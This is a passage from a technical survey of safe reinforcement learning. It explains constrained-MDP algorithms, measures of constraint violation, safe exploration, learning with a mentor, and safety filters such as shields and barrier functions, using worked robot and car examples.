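Here $\hat c$ and $\hat r$ are averages of past observations, $\beta$ is the uncertainty about them, and $\beta^P$ is the uncertainty about where the action leads. Both uncertainties shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried the action. The factor $H$, the number of steps in an episode, appears because a wrong prediction of the next state can affect the cost of every later step.

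The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest adjusted reward among those whose adjusted cost is within the limit, using the most favourable transition probabilities compatible with the data. A policy could stay within the limit in this favourable model but exceed it in the real environment. Bura and colleagues prove that the true expected cost exceeds the cost in the model by at most the amount that the $\beta^P$ term adds to the adjusted cost. Therefore, with probability at least $1-5\delta$, every policy from the first episode to the last stays within the limit, where $\delta$ is a small number that the engineer chooses.

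The bonus on the reward, known as optimism, counteracts the pessimism. Without it, the agent has little reason to retry an action it has rarely tried, because that action's estimated cost is high. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) presents OptPess-LP, which also starts from a known safe policy but needs only an upper bound on that policy's cost. OptPess-LP adds a bonus to the reward too, but it is more pessimistic about cost than DOPE and does not use the most favourable transition probabilities. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, it stayed with the safe policy for long stretches and lost a lot of reward.

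The bonus has to be larger when the baseline's margin $d-d_b$ is small, because pessimism then restricts the agent more. If the slow corridor were wet on 4 per cent of deliveries, the margin for exploration would be only 0.01, and the robot could at first go fast on only about 1 per cent of deliveries instead of 5.

Pessimism also raises the baseline policy's adjusted cost, which is above the limit before the agent has much data, so the calculation may have no solution. DOPE therefore starts with on the order of $S^2AH^4/(d-d_b)^2$ episodes in which it runs only the baseline, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a margin of 2, the formula gives 1.6 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The robot in the corridors could skip this phase because it knew the cost of the slow corridor exactly.

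Over $K$ episodes, DOPE's regret is of order $SH^3\sqrt{AK}/(d-d_b)$, so the average loss per episode shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) replaces $H^3$ with $H^{2.5}$, using an algorithm called DOPE+. The cost of the remaining steps cannot vary by its full range at every step of an episode, so DOPE+ can be less pessimistic about transitions. The main coefficient in its correction is $8\sqrt{H}$, compared with $2H$ in the comparable version of DOPE. The new coefficient is smaller only for episodes of more than 16 steps, and the DOPE+ correction also has extra terms. Yu and colleagues also found and fixed a small flaw in DOPE. Its correction for uncertain transitions can grow when new data arrive, but the proof requires that it never grow.

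These algorithms solve a linear program over all the states, which is impractical when there are very many. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, avoid this for tasks in which rewards, costs and transitions are linear in a limited number of known features. Their algorithm searches for a single number that sets the balance between optimism and pessimism, and its computing time does not depend on the number of states. It uses the safe policy only when its estimate of that policy's safety is still uncertain. For the simplest case, with one decision per round, the paper proves that the number of times this happens grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The regret still grows in inverse proportion to the margin, and it is not known whether this is necessary.

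The experimental evidence comes from very small problems. Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a loop of three states and on a simulated media player that could use a fast connection for at most half of its steps on average. In 20 runs of each, DOPE and OptPess-LP had no violations, while an algorithm without pessimism had many. More cautious baselines led to modestly more regret.

Zero violation again refers only to expected cost, so the corridor robot still crosses a wet floor about once in 200 deliveries at the start and once in 22 by the last row of the table. The guarantee also depends on accurate cost readings. If the moisture sensor missed half of the wet crossings, the upper bound would fall towards 0.05, and the robot would eventually go fast almost every time, at twice the permitted risk.

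### Violations that cancel and violations that add up

Without a known safe policy, the agent's first attempts may break the limit, and the most a theorem can offer is that the violations add up slowly. Many papers add up the excess cost of every episode and let episodes below the limit offset those above it. Others count only the episodes above it. If $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$ and $[x]_+$ means $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, the two totals are

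$$\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\right]_+ \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_C(\pi_k)-d\big]_+.$$

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, consider an agent whose policy is one unit above the limit in half of its $K$ episodes and one unit below it in the other half. The total violation is 0 if the episodes below the limit cancel those above it, and $K/2$ otherwise.

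A step-wise measure is even stricter. It compares each action's mean cost with a threshold and adds up any excess, so a cautious action cannot offset a risky one, even within the same policy. The table below applies all three measures to 10,000 deliveries, with 0.05 as both the limit and the threshold.

| Robot's behaviour | With cancellation | Without cancellation | Step-wise | Wet crossings in the first 5,000 deliveries |
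|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin before each delivery | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Alternates between fast and slow | 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Fast for 5,000 deliveries, then slow | 0 | 250 | 250 | 500 |

All three robots make 500 wet crossings on average over the whole period, so cancellation is harmless if only the total number of incidents matters. It hides harm when the early and late incidents affect different people. The third robot's neighbours face twice the permitted risk in the first half of the period, and a patient who received too much anaesthetic is not helped if the next patient receives too little. Cancellation also hides harm that grows faster than the cost.

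An algorithm that has no safe policy to start from can be optimistic about cost as well as reward, treating a policy as safe until the data show otherwise. In the corridor example, the robot goes fast every time until the lower 95 per cent bound on the risk rises above 0.05, which takes about 600 crossings. About 60 of those are wet, while the limit would allow 30. After 10,000 fast crossings, the robot still goes fast on 57 per cent of deliveries, so it slightly exceeds the limit. The excess in each episode is about as large as the remaining uncertainty, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes, so the total excess grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$. Yu and colleagues report that OptCMDP, an algorithm from 2020, has regret and uncancelled violation of this order.

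Zhu and colleagues prove bounds of order $\sqrt{K}$ for both quantities even when an adversary changes the costs from episode to episode, as long as some policy satisfies the constraint in every episode. Their algorithm needs neither a known safe policy nor a safety margin. In the adversarial case, it needs the cost of every action after each episode, including actions it did not take. For the robot, somebody would have to report whether the fast corridor was wet while the robot was using the slow one.

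Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, keep the uncancelled violation almost constant, however long training lasts. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, is a primal-dual method that aims below the limit by a buffer $\varepsilon_t$, which shrinks as $t^{-1/6}$ over the episodes $t$. An entropy bonus and a penalty on large multipliers suppress the usual oscillations. In each episode the violation is at most

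$$\big[\text{learning error at episode } t - \varepsilon_t\big]_+.$$

The buffer is chosen to be large enough to cover the learning error, which shrinks at least as fast as the buffer does. The violation is therefore zero from some episode onwards, and all of the total violation comes from the early episodes.

The buffer reduces reward. Regret grows as $T^{5/6}$ over $T$ episodes, so halving the average regret takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with 4 times for an algorithm whose regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$. The "almost constant" bound on violations can also be very large, because the proof assumes the worst possible violation for an initial stretch of episodes. The formula for the length of that stretch contains $H^9$, which is about 500 billion for episodes of 20 steps. The algorithm needs the size of the safety margin as an input, but it does not need to know a safe policy.

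In experiments with 20 states and episodes of 5 steps, FlexDOME had almost no violation, while the violations of two other primal-dual methods kept growing. These runs used a buffer 100,000 times smaller than the theory prescribes, because the full buffer made the agent too cautious. The results show that a shrinking buffer is useful in practice, but they do not test the proven guarantee.

For step-wise constraints, Zuo and colleagues prove that their algorithm SVAE needs only that a safe policy exists from the starting state. To learn the safe subgraph described earlier, SVAE begins by treating every action as possibly safe. It discards an action once the lower bound on its cost exceeds the threshold, or once the action has led to a state that has no possibly safe actions left.

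In the worst case the step-wise violation grows as $\sqrt{K}$, but it grows far more slowly when every unsafe action is clearly unsafe. In the corridor example, the robot needs about 600 crossings to rule out the fast corridor. Each has an excess of 0.05, so the total violation reaches about 30 and then stops growing. If the risk were 0.051, the robot would need about 1.5 million crossings with an excess of 0.001 each, and the total would reach about 1,500. An action that is barely unsafe can therefore cause more total violation than one that is clearly unsafe. Zuo and colleagues also prove that every algorithm must lose some reward while it learns which actions are unsafe.

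| Algorithm | Must know a safe policy? | Regret | Total violation, without cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOPE and DOPE+ | Yes | $\sqrt{K}$ | 0 |
| Zhu and colleagues' algorithm | No | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ |
| FlexDOME | No, but needs the margin | $K^{5/6}$ | Almost constant |
| SVAE (step-wise) | No | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$, or almost constant for clearly unsafe actions |

Sometimes the agent does not know the limit either. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the examples of a car on unfamiliar roads and the dose of a new drug. Its algorithm estimates the limit from noisy observations during training. Regret and violation both grow as $\sqrt{T}$, but safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones in this measure of violation.

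### Expanding outwards from a safe region

Keeping violations low is not enough for a Mars rover, because nobody can pull it out of a crater. But the rover starts on ground that is evidently safe, and the ground a metre away is probably similar. An agent can use this similarity to explore outwards, entering a new place only when measurements taken nearby show that it is safe. SafeMDP, which Turchetta and colleagues introduced in 2016, works this way for agents that know where their moves lead but not which places are safe.

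The agent models safety with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every place. The standard deviation is small near places the agent has measured and grows with distance from them. Suppose the rover must stay off slopes steeper than 25 degrees. Before measuring anything, it expects a slope of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 5. It also assumes that the slopes at two places $x$ metres apart have a correlation of $\rho = e^{-x^2/8}$. It then measures the slope at its starting point exactly and gets 10 degrees. At distance $x$, the model now gives

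$$\mu = 20 + \rho\,(10-20), \qquad \sigma = 5\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

The rover treats a place as safe if the upper bound $\mu + 2\sigma$ is at most 25 degrees.

| Distance from the start | Upper bound after the first measurement | Upper bound after also measuring 14° at 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 15.9° | 13.0° |
| 2 metres | 21.9° | 14.0° |
| 3 metres | 26.2° | 20.7° |
| 4 metres | 28.6° | 26.1° |

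At first the rover may go 2 metres. The measurement it takes there lowers the bound at 3 metres from 26.2 to 20.7 degrees, so it may go one metre further and repeat the process. Rewards don't affect this phase. SafeMDP chooses its next measurement from the places that could enlarge the safe region, giving priority to those with the greatest uncertainty. The safety proofs use a multiplier larger than 2 so that all the bounds hold at once for as long as the agent explores.

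An agent can get stuck in a place that is safe. Suppose the rover can drive off a ledge onto flat ground but cannot climb back up. The backward recursion from the unsafe states would not exclude that ground, because the rover could stay there forever without a violation, but the rover could never explore anywhere else. SafeMDP therefore adds a place to the safe region only if the agent can both reach it and return from it through places it already knows to be safe. Moldovan and Abbeel proposed a similar requirement in 2012 for agents that are unsure where their actions lead. Such an agent may follow an exploration policy only if, according to its current beliefs, it will very probably still be able to return.

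This kind of exploration can stop early. If a band of 26-degree slopes surrounds the rover, it will never see the plateau behind them, however valuable it is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that neither work gives a regret bound. The guarantee also depends on how smooth the ground is. If the slope can jump from 14 to 30 degrees within a metre, the rover's model will make wrong predictions with high confidence, and its earlier measurements won't reveal the error.

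Wachi and colleagues replace the way back with an emergency stop that returns the agent to the start of the episode. Their method, MASE, allows an action only if its estimated cost plus the uncertainty is within the current threshold. When no action passes, the agent stops and receives a penalty for the step that brought it there. The penalty is a constant divided by the smallest uncertainty among the available actions. With a constant of 1, the penalty rises from 2 to 100 as that uncertainty falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

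The agent thus learns to avoid states where it is certain to have no safe action, without permanently avoiding states it knows little about. MASE also recalculates old penalties as the uncertainty shrinks. A version with a Gaussian process and a deep network had no violations during training on a grid world and in Safety Gym, and earned more reward than the methods it was compared with. However, each stop may require a person to fetch the robot, and some places have no safe way to stop.

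### Asking a mentor

An agent can solve Heaven or Hell by asking one question of someone who knows the answer. In the work of Plaut and colleagues, the agent can ask a human mentor for help at any step, and the mentor shows what they would do in the agent's current state. The agent does not know the mentor's policy at the start, whereas DOPE must be given a safe policy. The goal is for the agent to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

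The 2024 paper deals only with avoiding catastrophes, meaning harms that the agent cannot repair. If $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before, the agent survives all $T$ steps with probability $\mu_1\mu_2\cdots\mu_T$. An agent with a risk of 0.001 per step has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so a low average risk is not enough. The total extra risk that the agent takes over all steps, compared with the mentor, has to approach zero as $T$ grows.

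Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor can always avoid one. This is because the mentor's policy may be too irregular to learn. Their positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an agent could learn from examples in an ordinary problem where catastrophes cannot happen.

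It also requires what they call local generalization. If the mentor's action in a state $s'$ is $\pi^m(s')$, using that action in a different state $s$ may increase the risk only in proportion to the distance between the two states:

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

The constant $L$ is the same everywhere, but the agent does not need to know it. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a doctor's response to a 3-millimetre spot is probably also right for a 3.1-millimetre one. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, the assumption fails unless the state description places the two spots far apart.

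The agent keeps a list of the states in which it asked the mentor for help because they were unfamiliar, together with the mentor's answers. At each step, a standard learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent finds the nearest listed state in which the mentor took that action. If that state is closer than some distance $\varepsilon$, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and adds the state and the answer to the list. The agent also asks at random from time to time to improve the learning algorithm's proposals.

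The 2025 paper extends this from survival to reward, in environments with no resets and infinitely many states. Taking a wrong turn once can cost the agent the reward of every later step, so the regret in reward can be up to $T+1$ times the regret in avoiding catastrophe. The second has to approach zero if the first is to grow more slowly than $T$. Plaut and colleagues prove that it does. If $n$ numbers describe a state, then regret and the number of questions both grow as

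$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

up to logarithms and factors that do not depend on $T$. The number of questions also depends on how widely the states are spread. Averaged over all steps, both quantities approach zero, so the agent ends up nearly as good as the mentor and asks ever more rarely. In earlier results of this kind the number of states was finite, and an agent with enough time could ask about every one of them.

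The exponent is close to 1 unless $n$ is small. The agent needs a list that covers the whole space to be sure that a listed state is nearby. At a spacing of 0.1, this takes about 100 states for a unit square and about 10 billion for a ten-dimensional unit cube. The next table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Numbers that describe a state | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
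|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^6$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

A robot with a camera has thousands of numbers in its state, so under the theorem it would ask the mentor for help almost constantly. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that examples from the mentor before training could considerably reduce the number of questions. They also point out that the agent must observe the full state and measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation.

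The agent does not need to observe rewards or costs, because it learns only from the mentor's answers. A delivery robot could therefore work without a moisture sensor if the mentor knows which corridor to take. It would also copy the mentor's mistakes, since the theorem compares it with the mentor, not with the best safe policy. If the mentor always takes the fast corridor, the robot will learn to do the same and cross a wet floor in one delivery in ten.

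## How do shields, barrier functions and reachability analysis block unsafe actions?

An engineer who knows how a car brakes can put a safety filter between the learning agent and the car. When the policy proposes an action, the filter checks whether the car could still avoid every constraint violation after taking it. If not, the filter sends the car a different action. The safety guarantee holds from the first step of training because it does not depend on what the agent has learned.

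*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines the check as a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 if the filter has verified that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. A verified action leads only to safe states in which at least one verified action exists, so an agent that starts in such a state can stay safe until the episode ends by taking only verified actions. The methods below differ mainly in how they compute $\varphi$.

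### A braking car

The car from the earlier example drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second. With full braking of 5 metres per second squared, it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from speed $v$, which is 10 metres here. If the car can change its acceleration only every half second, coasting takes it 5 metres closer to the wall before it can brake, so coasting is safe only if the wall is at least 15 metres away. The same calculation works for other actions.

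| Action for the next half second | Distance travelled | Speed afterwards | Distance then needed to stop | Safe if the wall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 5.25 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | 17.35 m away |
| Coast | 5 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 15 m away |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 4.75 m | 9 m/s | 8.1 m | 12.85 m away |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 4.375 m | 7.5 m/s | 5.625 m | 10 m away |

At 16 metres, the filter blocks acceleration. At 14 metres it also blocks coasting, and at 12 metres full braking is the only action in the table that it allows. At 9 metres it blocks every action because the state is already irrecoverable.

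A filter that checked only the present state would let the car coast at 14 metres from the wall, because the car could still stop from there. Half a second later the car would be 9 metres away, and it would hit the wall at about 3 metres per second even with full braking.

The filter's guarantee depends on its model of the car. If the brakes achieve only 4 metres per second squared on a damp road, coasting is safe only when the car is at least 17.5 metres from the wall. If the distance reading is 0.2 seconds old, the car is 2 metres closer to the wall than the filter assumes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, requires enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching. Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, meaning one that includes every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, even if it also includes behaviours the system cannot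 produce. Disturbances must have a known bound. A filter designed for damp roads gives no guarantee on ice, where the car might need 25 metres to stop.

### Shields and safety games

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the filter for systems with a finite model by solving a game. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

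The construction has five steps:

1. The engineer writes the safety rules as an automaton, which here also records how recently the valve switched.
2. The engineer writes a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes how the water level can change. It needs no probabilities and can leave out the heater's energy use, which does not affect safety.
3. Software combines the two into a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action.
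4. The software works backwards from the violations, as in the stairwell example, and removes every state from which the environment can force a violation. The remaining states form the winning region.
5. At each step, the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region.

The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. When the water is low, the shield opens the valve until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes and before it may open again.

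Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never breaks the rules and always has an allowed action if it starts in the winning region and the abstraction covers its behaviour. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and the history so far, no later choices could guarantee safety after that action.

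However, if an observation contradicts the abstraction, the game counts as won and the shield stops restricting the agent. This rule is convenient for the proof but a poor choice for a real tank with a leak, where an engineer would want an alarm or a fallback.

In their experiments, a simulated car with a shield never crashed while it learned to drive around a block, whereas an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Computing the shield took two seconds. Shielded agents also learned faster in the water tank, and in the Atari game Seaquest the shield prevented violations without changing the score.

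### Shields that allow some risk

A shield of this kind would always block the fast corridor, because the floor might be wet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses probabilities instead. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, give the usual rule. Let $\text{val}_h(s,a)$ be the probability of staying safe for $h$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks $a$ if

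$$\text{val}_h(s,a) < \lambda \max_{a'} \text{val}_h(s,a'),$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

Suppose the delivery robot has 20 deliveries ahead of it and $\lambda = 0.85$. Going slow has a value of 1. Going fast has a value of 0.9, because the robot could go slow for the rest of the day, so the shield allows the fast corridor. The shield repeats this calculation before each delivery and allows the fast corridor every time, because it always calculates the value of going fast as if the robot will go slow afterwards. But it never requires the robot to go slow, and a robot that goes fast all day crosses a wet floor on 88 per cent of days, although every action passed the test.

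*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out this flaw and proves that no shield can repair it without blocking some safe policies. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to the left or right ward, where it can either wait or take an action that always causes a collision, and the probability of a collision must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one ward, whichever it is, meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always causes a collision. When the robot is in the left ward, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one, so to rule out the policy that is dangerous in both, it must also rule out at least one of the two acceptable policies.

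A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about situations it does not observe. In experiments by Heck and colleagues, pessimistic shields allowed the same actions as shields that tolerate no risk. Optimistic shields, which assume the best, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Heck and colleagues also build shields that begin cautiously and add permissions one at a time, from a log or during operation, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. These shields are safe and allow much more, but may need very many recorded situations.

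Another solution is to have the agent declare how it will divide the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on the chance of reaching an unsafe state when the agent acts as safely as possible. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to environments whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. The agent has a risk budget $y$. Along with its action, it chooses a budget $v(s')$ of at least $\beta(s')$ for every possible next state, and the shield accepts the choice if

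$$\mathbb{E}_{a,v}\left[\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,v(s')\right] \le y.$$

The average budget never increases, and an unsafe state always requires a budget of 1, so the chance of reaching an unsafe state is at most the initial budget. With a budget of 5 per cent a day, the robot can go fast on its first delivery with probability 0.5, which uses the whole budget, or with probability 0.25, which leaves about half for later. In the two wards, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right before the coin lands, which gives the shield the information it lacked in Heck and colleagues' example.

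Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one, where "safe" means safe for all transition probabilities in the set. If the set comes from data and contains the true probabilities with high confidence, the shield is safe in the real environment with the same confidence, both during and after training. For example, if the true risk of a fast crossing is 0.1, a log of 20 fast crossings will show only dry ones 12 per cent of the time. A shield that uses the observed frequency would then set the risk to zero and let the robot go fast every time. With a limit of 0.05 per delivery, a shield that uses a 95 per cent upper bound on the risk would let it go fast only 36 per cent of the time. In the paper's experiments, shields based on simple frequencies could violate the limit, while the Hamel-De le Court shield stayed within it and allowed higher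 rewards as the data grew.

The data have to come from earlier runs or a simulator. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate the probabilities while the agent explores, but their method requires knowing in advance which transitions are possible. Tappler and colleagues' method does not require this knowledge. Their first shield allows every action, so the agent can make mistakes early on, and later shields improve as the agent collects more data. On slippery grid worlds, these later shields prevented many violations.

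### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Speeds and distances vary continuously, so an engineer must divide them into a finite number of cells to use a game. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, assigns every state a number instead of a yes or no. The number is the closest the system will come to failure if the agent acts as safely as possible and disturbances are as bad as possible.

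The engineer first defines a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere, such as the distance to the wall. If action $a$ and disturbance $w$ lead from state $s$ to $f(s,a,w)$, the safety value satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\; \max_a \min_w V(f(s,a,w))\right\}.$$

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the version without disturbances. A computer can solve the equation by starting with $V = \ell$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. Because the equation takes the minimum with $\ell(s)$, the value reflects the worst moment of a run, so a safe ending cannot make up for an earlier collision.

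For a car at distance $x$ from the wall and speed $v$, without disturbances, the answer is $V = x - v^2/10$, the distance that remains after full braking. At 14 metres and 10 metres per second, $V$ is 4. Coasting for half a second would lower it to $-1$, so the filter blocks that action. If the brakes might be as weak as 4 metres per second squared, the worst case gives $V = x - v^2/8$.

The states with $V \ge 0$ form the largest set in which the system can stay safe forever. From each of them, some action keeps the system in the set whatever the disturbance. If the system starts in this set, a filter that intervenes only when the proposed action could take the system out of it prevents every failure and blocks nothing unnecessarily. This requires a correct or conservative model and disturbances within the assumed bound.

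$V$ is hard to compute. A grid with 100 values per variable has 100 million points for four variables and a trillion for six. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables, while *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts it at six.

### Barrier functions

The reachability filter lets a car approach a wall at full speed until the last safe moment, and then brakes hard. A control barrier function makes the intervention earlier and gentler. It is a function $h$ that is never negative in the safe set and always negative in failure states, together with a limit on how fast it may shrink:

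$$h(f(s,a)) \ge \alpha\,h(s), \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the proposed action. After $t$ steps, $h$ is at least $\alpha^t$ times its initial value, so a system that starts with $h \ge 0$ never leaves the safe set. If there are disturbances, the condition has to hold under the worst one.

For the car, $h = x - v^2/10$ works as a barrier function. Coasting at 10 metres per second reduces $h$ by 5 every half second, so $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes.

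| $\alpha$ | Coasting at 10 m/s allowed if the wall is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 m away |
| 0.5 | 20 m away |
| 0.8 | 35 m away |

With $\alpha = 0$, the filter is the same as the reachability filter. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a car 20 metres from the wall must already brake at about 2.8 metres per second squared, although it could still accelerate without losing the ability to stop. A larger $\alpha$ gives a smoother ride and more distance from the wall, but the filter also intervenes when safety does not require it.

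The guarantee holds only if every state in the safe set has an action that satisfies the condition. The distance to the wall fails this test, because a car one metre away and approaching at 10 metres per second has $h = 1$ but will crash whatever it does. The reachability value $V$ passes wherever it is nonnegative, because the best action never lowers it, but it takes a lot of computation. Krasowski and colleagues note that finding a barrier function is hard in general, especially with moving obstacles. Once an engineer has one, running the filter takes little computation for many machines. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the continuous-time condition is also linear in the action, so standard software finds the closest safe action quickly.

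### Testing a backup plan by simulation

A safety filter can check one backup plan at a time instead of computing the whole safe set. Before each step, it simulates the proposed action followed by a backup policy, such as full braking for a car. If the simulated car stops without hitting anything, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it runs the backup policy.

The proof is again by induction. The filter allowed the last action only after checking that the backup policy was safe from the state that followed, so it can use that policy if the next proposal fails. This requires a safe initial plan, an accurate simulation, and a final state in which the system can remain safe indefinitely, which is usually true of a parked car but not of an aircraft in flight with its engines off.

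The backup policy limits what the filter can allow. If the backup brakes at 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, the filter blocks coasting closer than 21.7 metres. If the backup can only brake, the filter also rules out situations in which the car could have steered around an obstacle.

Disturbances can make the real car deviate slightly from a simulated run, so checking one run is not enough. Set-based reachability analysis computes a region that contains every possible outcome and checks that the whole region is safe. Its computing time usually grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but it cannot represent regions of every shape. Curi and colleagues handle uncertain dynamics with a set of plausible models. Their filter picks the action closest to the proposed one, among those after which the backup policy has an acceptably low expected cost even under the worst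 plausible model. The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps and holds with high probability, provided the true dynamics belong to the set.

### What to do with a refused action

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep unsafe actions from reaching the system. A filter can replace an unsafe action with a safe one, project it onto the closest safe action, or mask unsafe actions so that the policy can't choose them. Suppose the car is 14 metres from the wall, moving at 10 metres per second, and the policy chooses to coast. Any braking of at least 0.91 metres per second squared is safe.

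| Method | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Replace with a fixed failsafe action | Brakes at 5 m/s² |
| Replace with a random safe action | Brakes at a random rate between 0.91 and 5 m/s² |
| Project | Brakes at 0.91 m/s² |
| Mask | Brakes at a rate between 0.91 and 5 m/s² that the policy chooses |

Projection changes the action least, but it leaves the car exactly on the edge of the safe set, where it must brake fully until it stops. It also needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist for choices such as "left ward" and "right ward". For a finite list of actions, masking divides the policy's probabilities among those that remain:

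$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

This means checking all the actions at every step, whereas replacement with a failsafe needs to check only the proposed one.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs for each. None of the filtered agents violated the constraints, while the unfiltered ones still did after training converged. On the quadrotor, replacement with random safe actions earned the most reward on average and needed fewer interventions than projection or masking. Their masking method for continuous actions could use only a box-shaped set centred in the full range of actions, which excludes some safe actions and may have lowered its reward. Two small control tasks are also too few to show that replacement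 is the best choice in general.

### Reward and learning under a filter

When a filter replaces an action, the learning algorithm must assign the reward to either the proposed action or the replacement. Suppose the policy proposes coasting towards a wall and the filter brakes instead. If the algorithm records the reward under "coast", the policy learns that coasting towards a wall is harmless, which is true only while the filter is running. The algorithm can instead record the braking action, or record "coast" with a penalty for triggering the filter.

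In the quadrotor experiments, agents trained with the penalty earned the highest reward and needed the fewest interventions under both replacement and projection. They also earned more than the unfiltered average. Safety does not depend on this penalty as it did on the fixed penalties in the corridor example. A badly chosen value may slow learning, but the filter still blocks unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still propose unsafe actions despite a penalty, so the shield has to stay on after training.

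Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not permanently reduce reward, which is a common worry about filters. A filter is perfect if it changes an action exactly when the action could take the system out of the largest safe set. The filter and the environment together form an ordinary MDP, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here. The filter leaves the best safe policy unchanged and blocks every unsafe action, so the best filtered policy gets exactly as much reward as the best safe policy. The proof also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the environment and the filter stay the same over time, and that every episode starts in the safe set.

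The theorem compares against policies that never fail. In the corridor example, a perfect filter always blocks the fast corridor, so the robot earns 6, while a limit on the average would let it earn 8. An overcautious filter can reduce reward further, and the theorem doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns.

Oh and colleagues tested filters on two driving tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, with five training runs each. With a filter that simulated a backup plan before each action, the agent had no violations in training. Its final rewards matched or exceeded those of constrained policy optimization and of an unfiltered agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. On the task of driving fast around a circle inside a walled square, it also learned faster, probably because it wasted less time on crashes.

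### When a neural network does the checking

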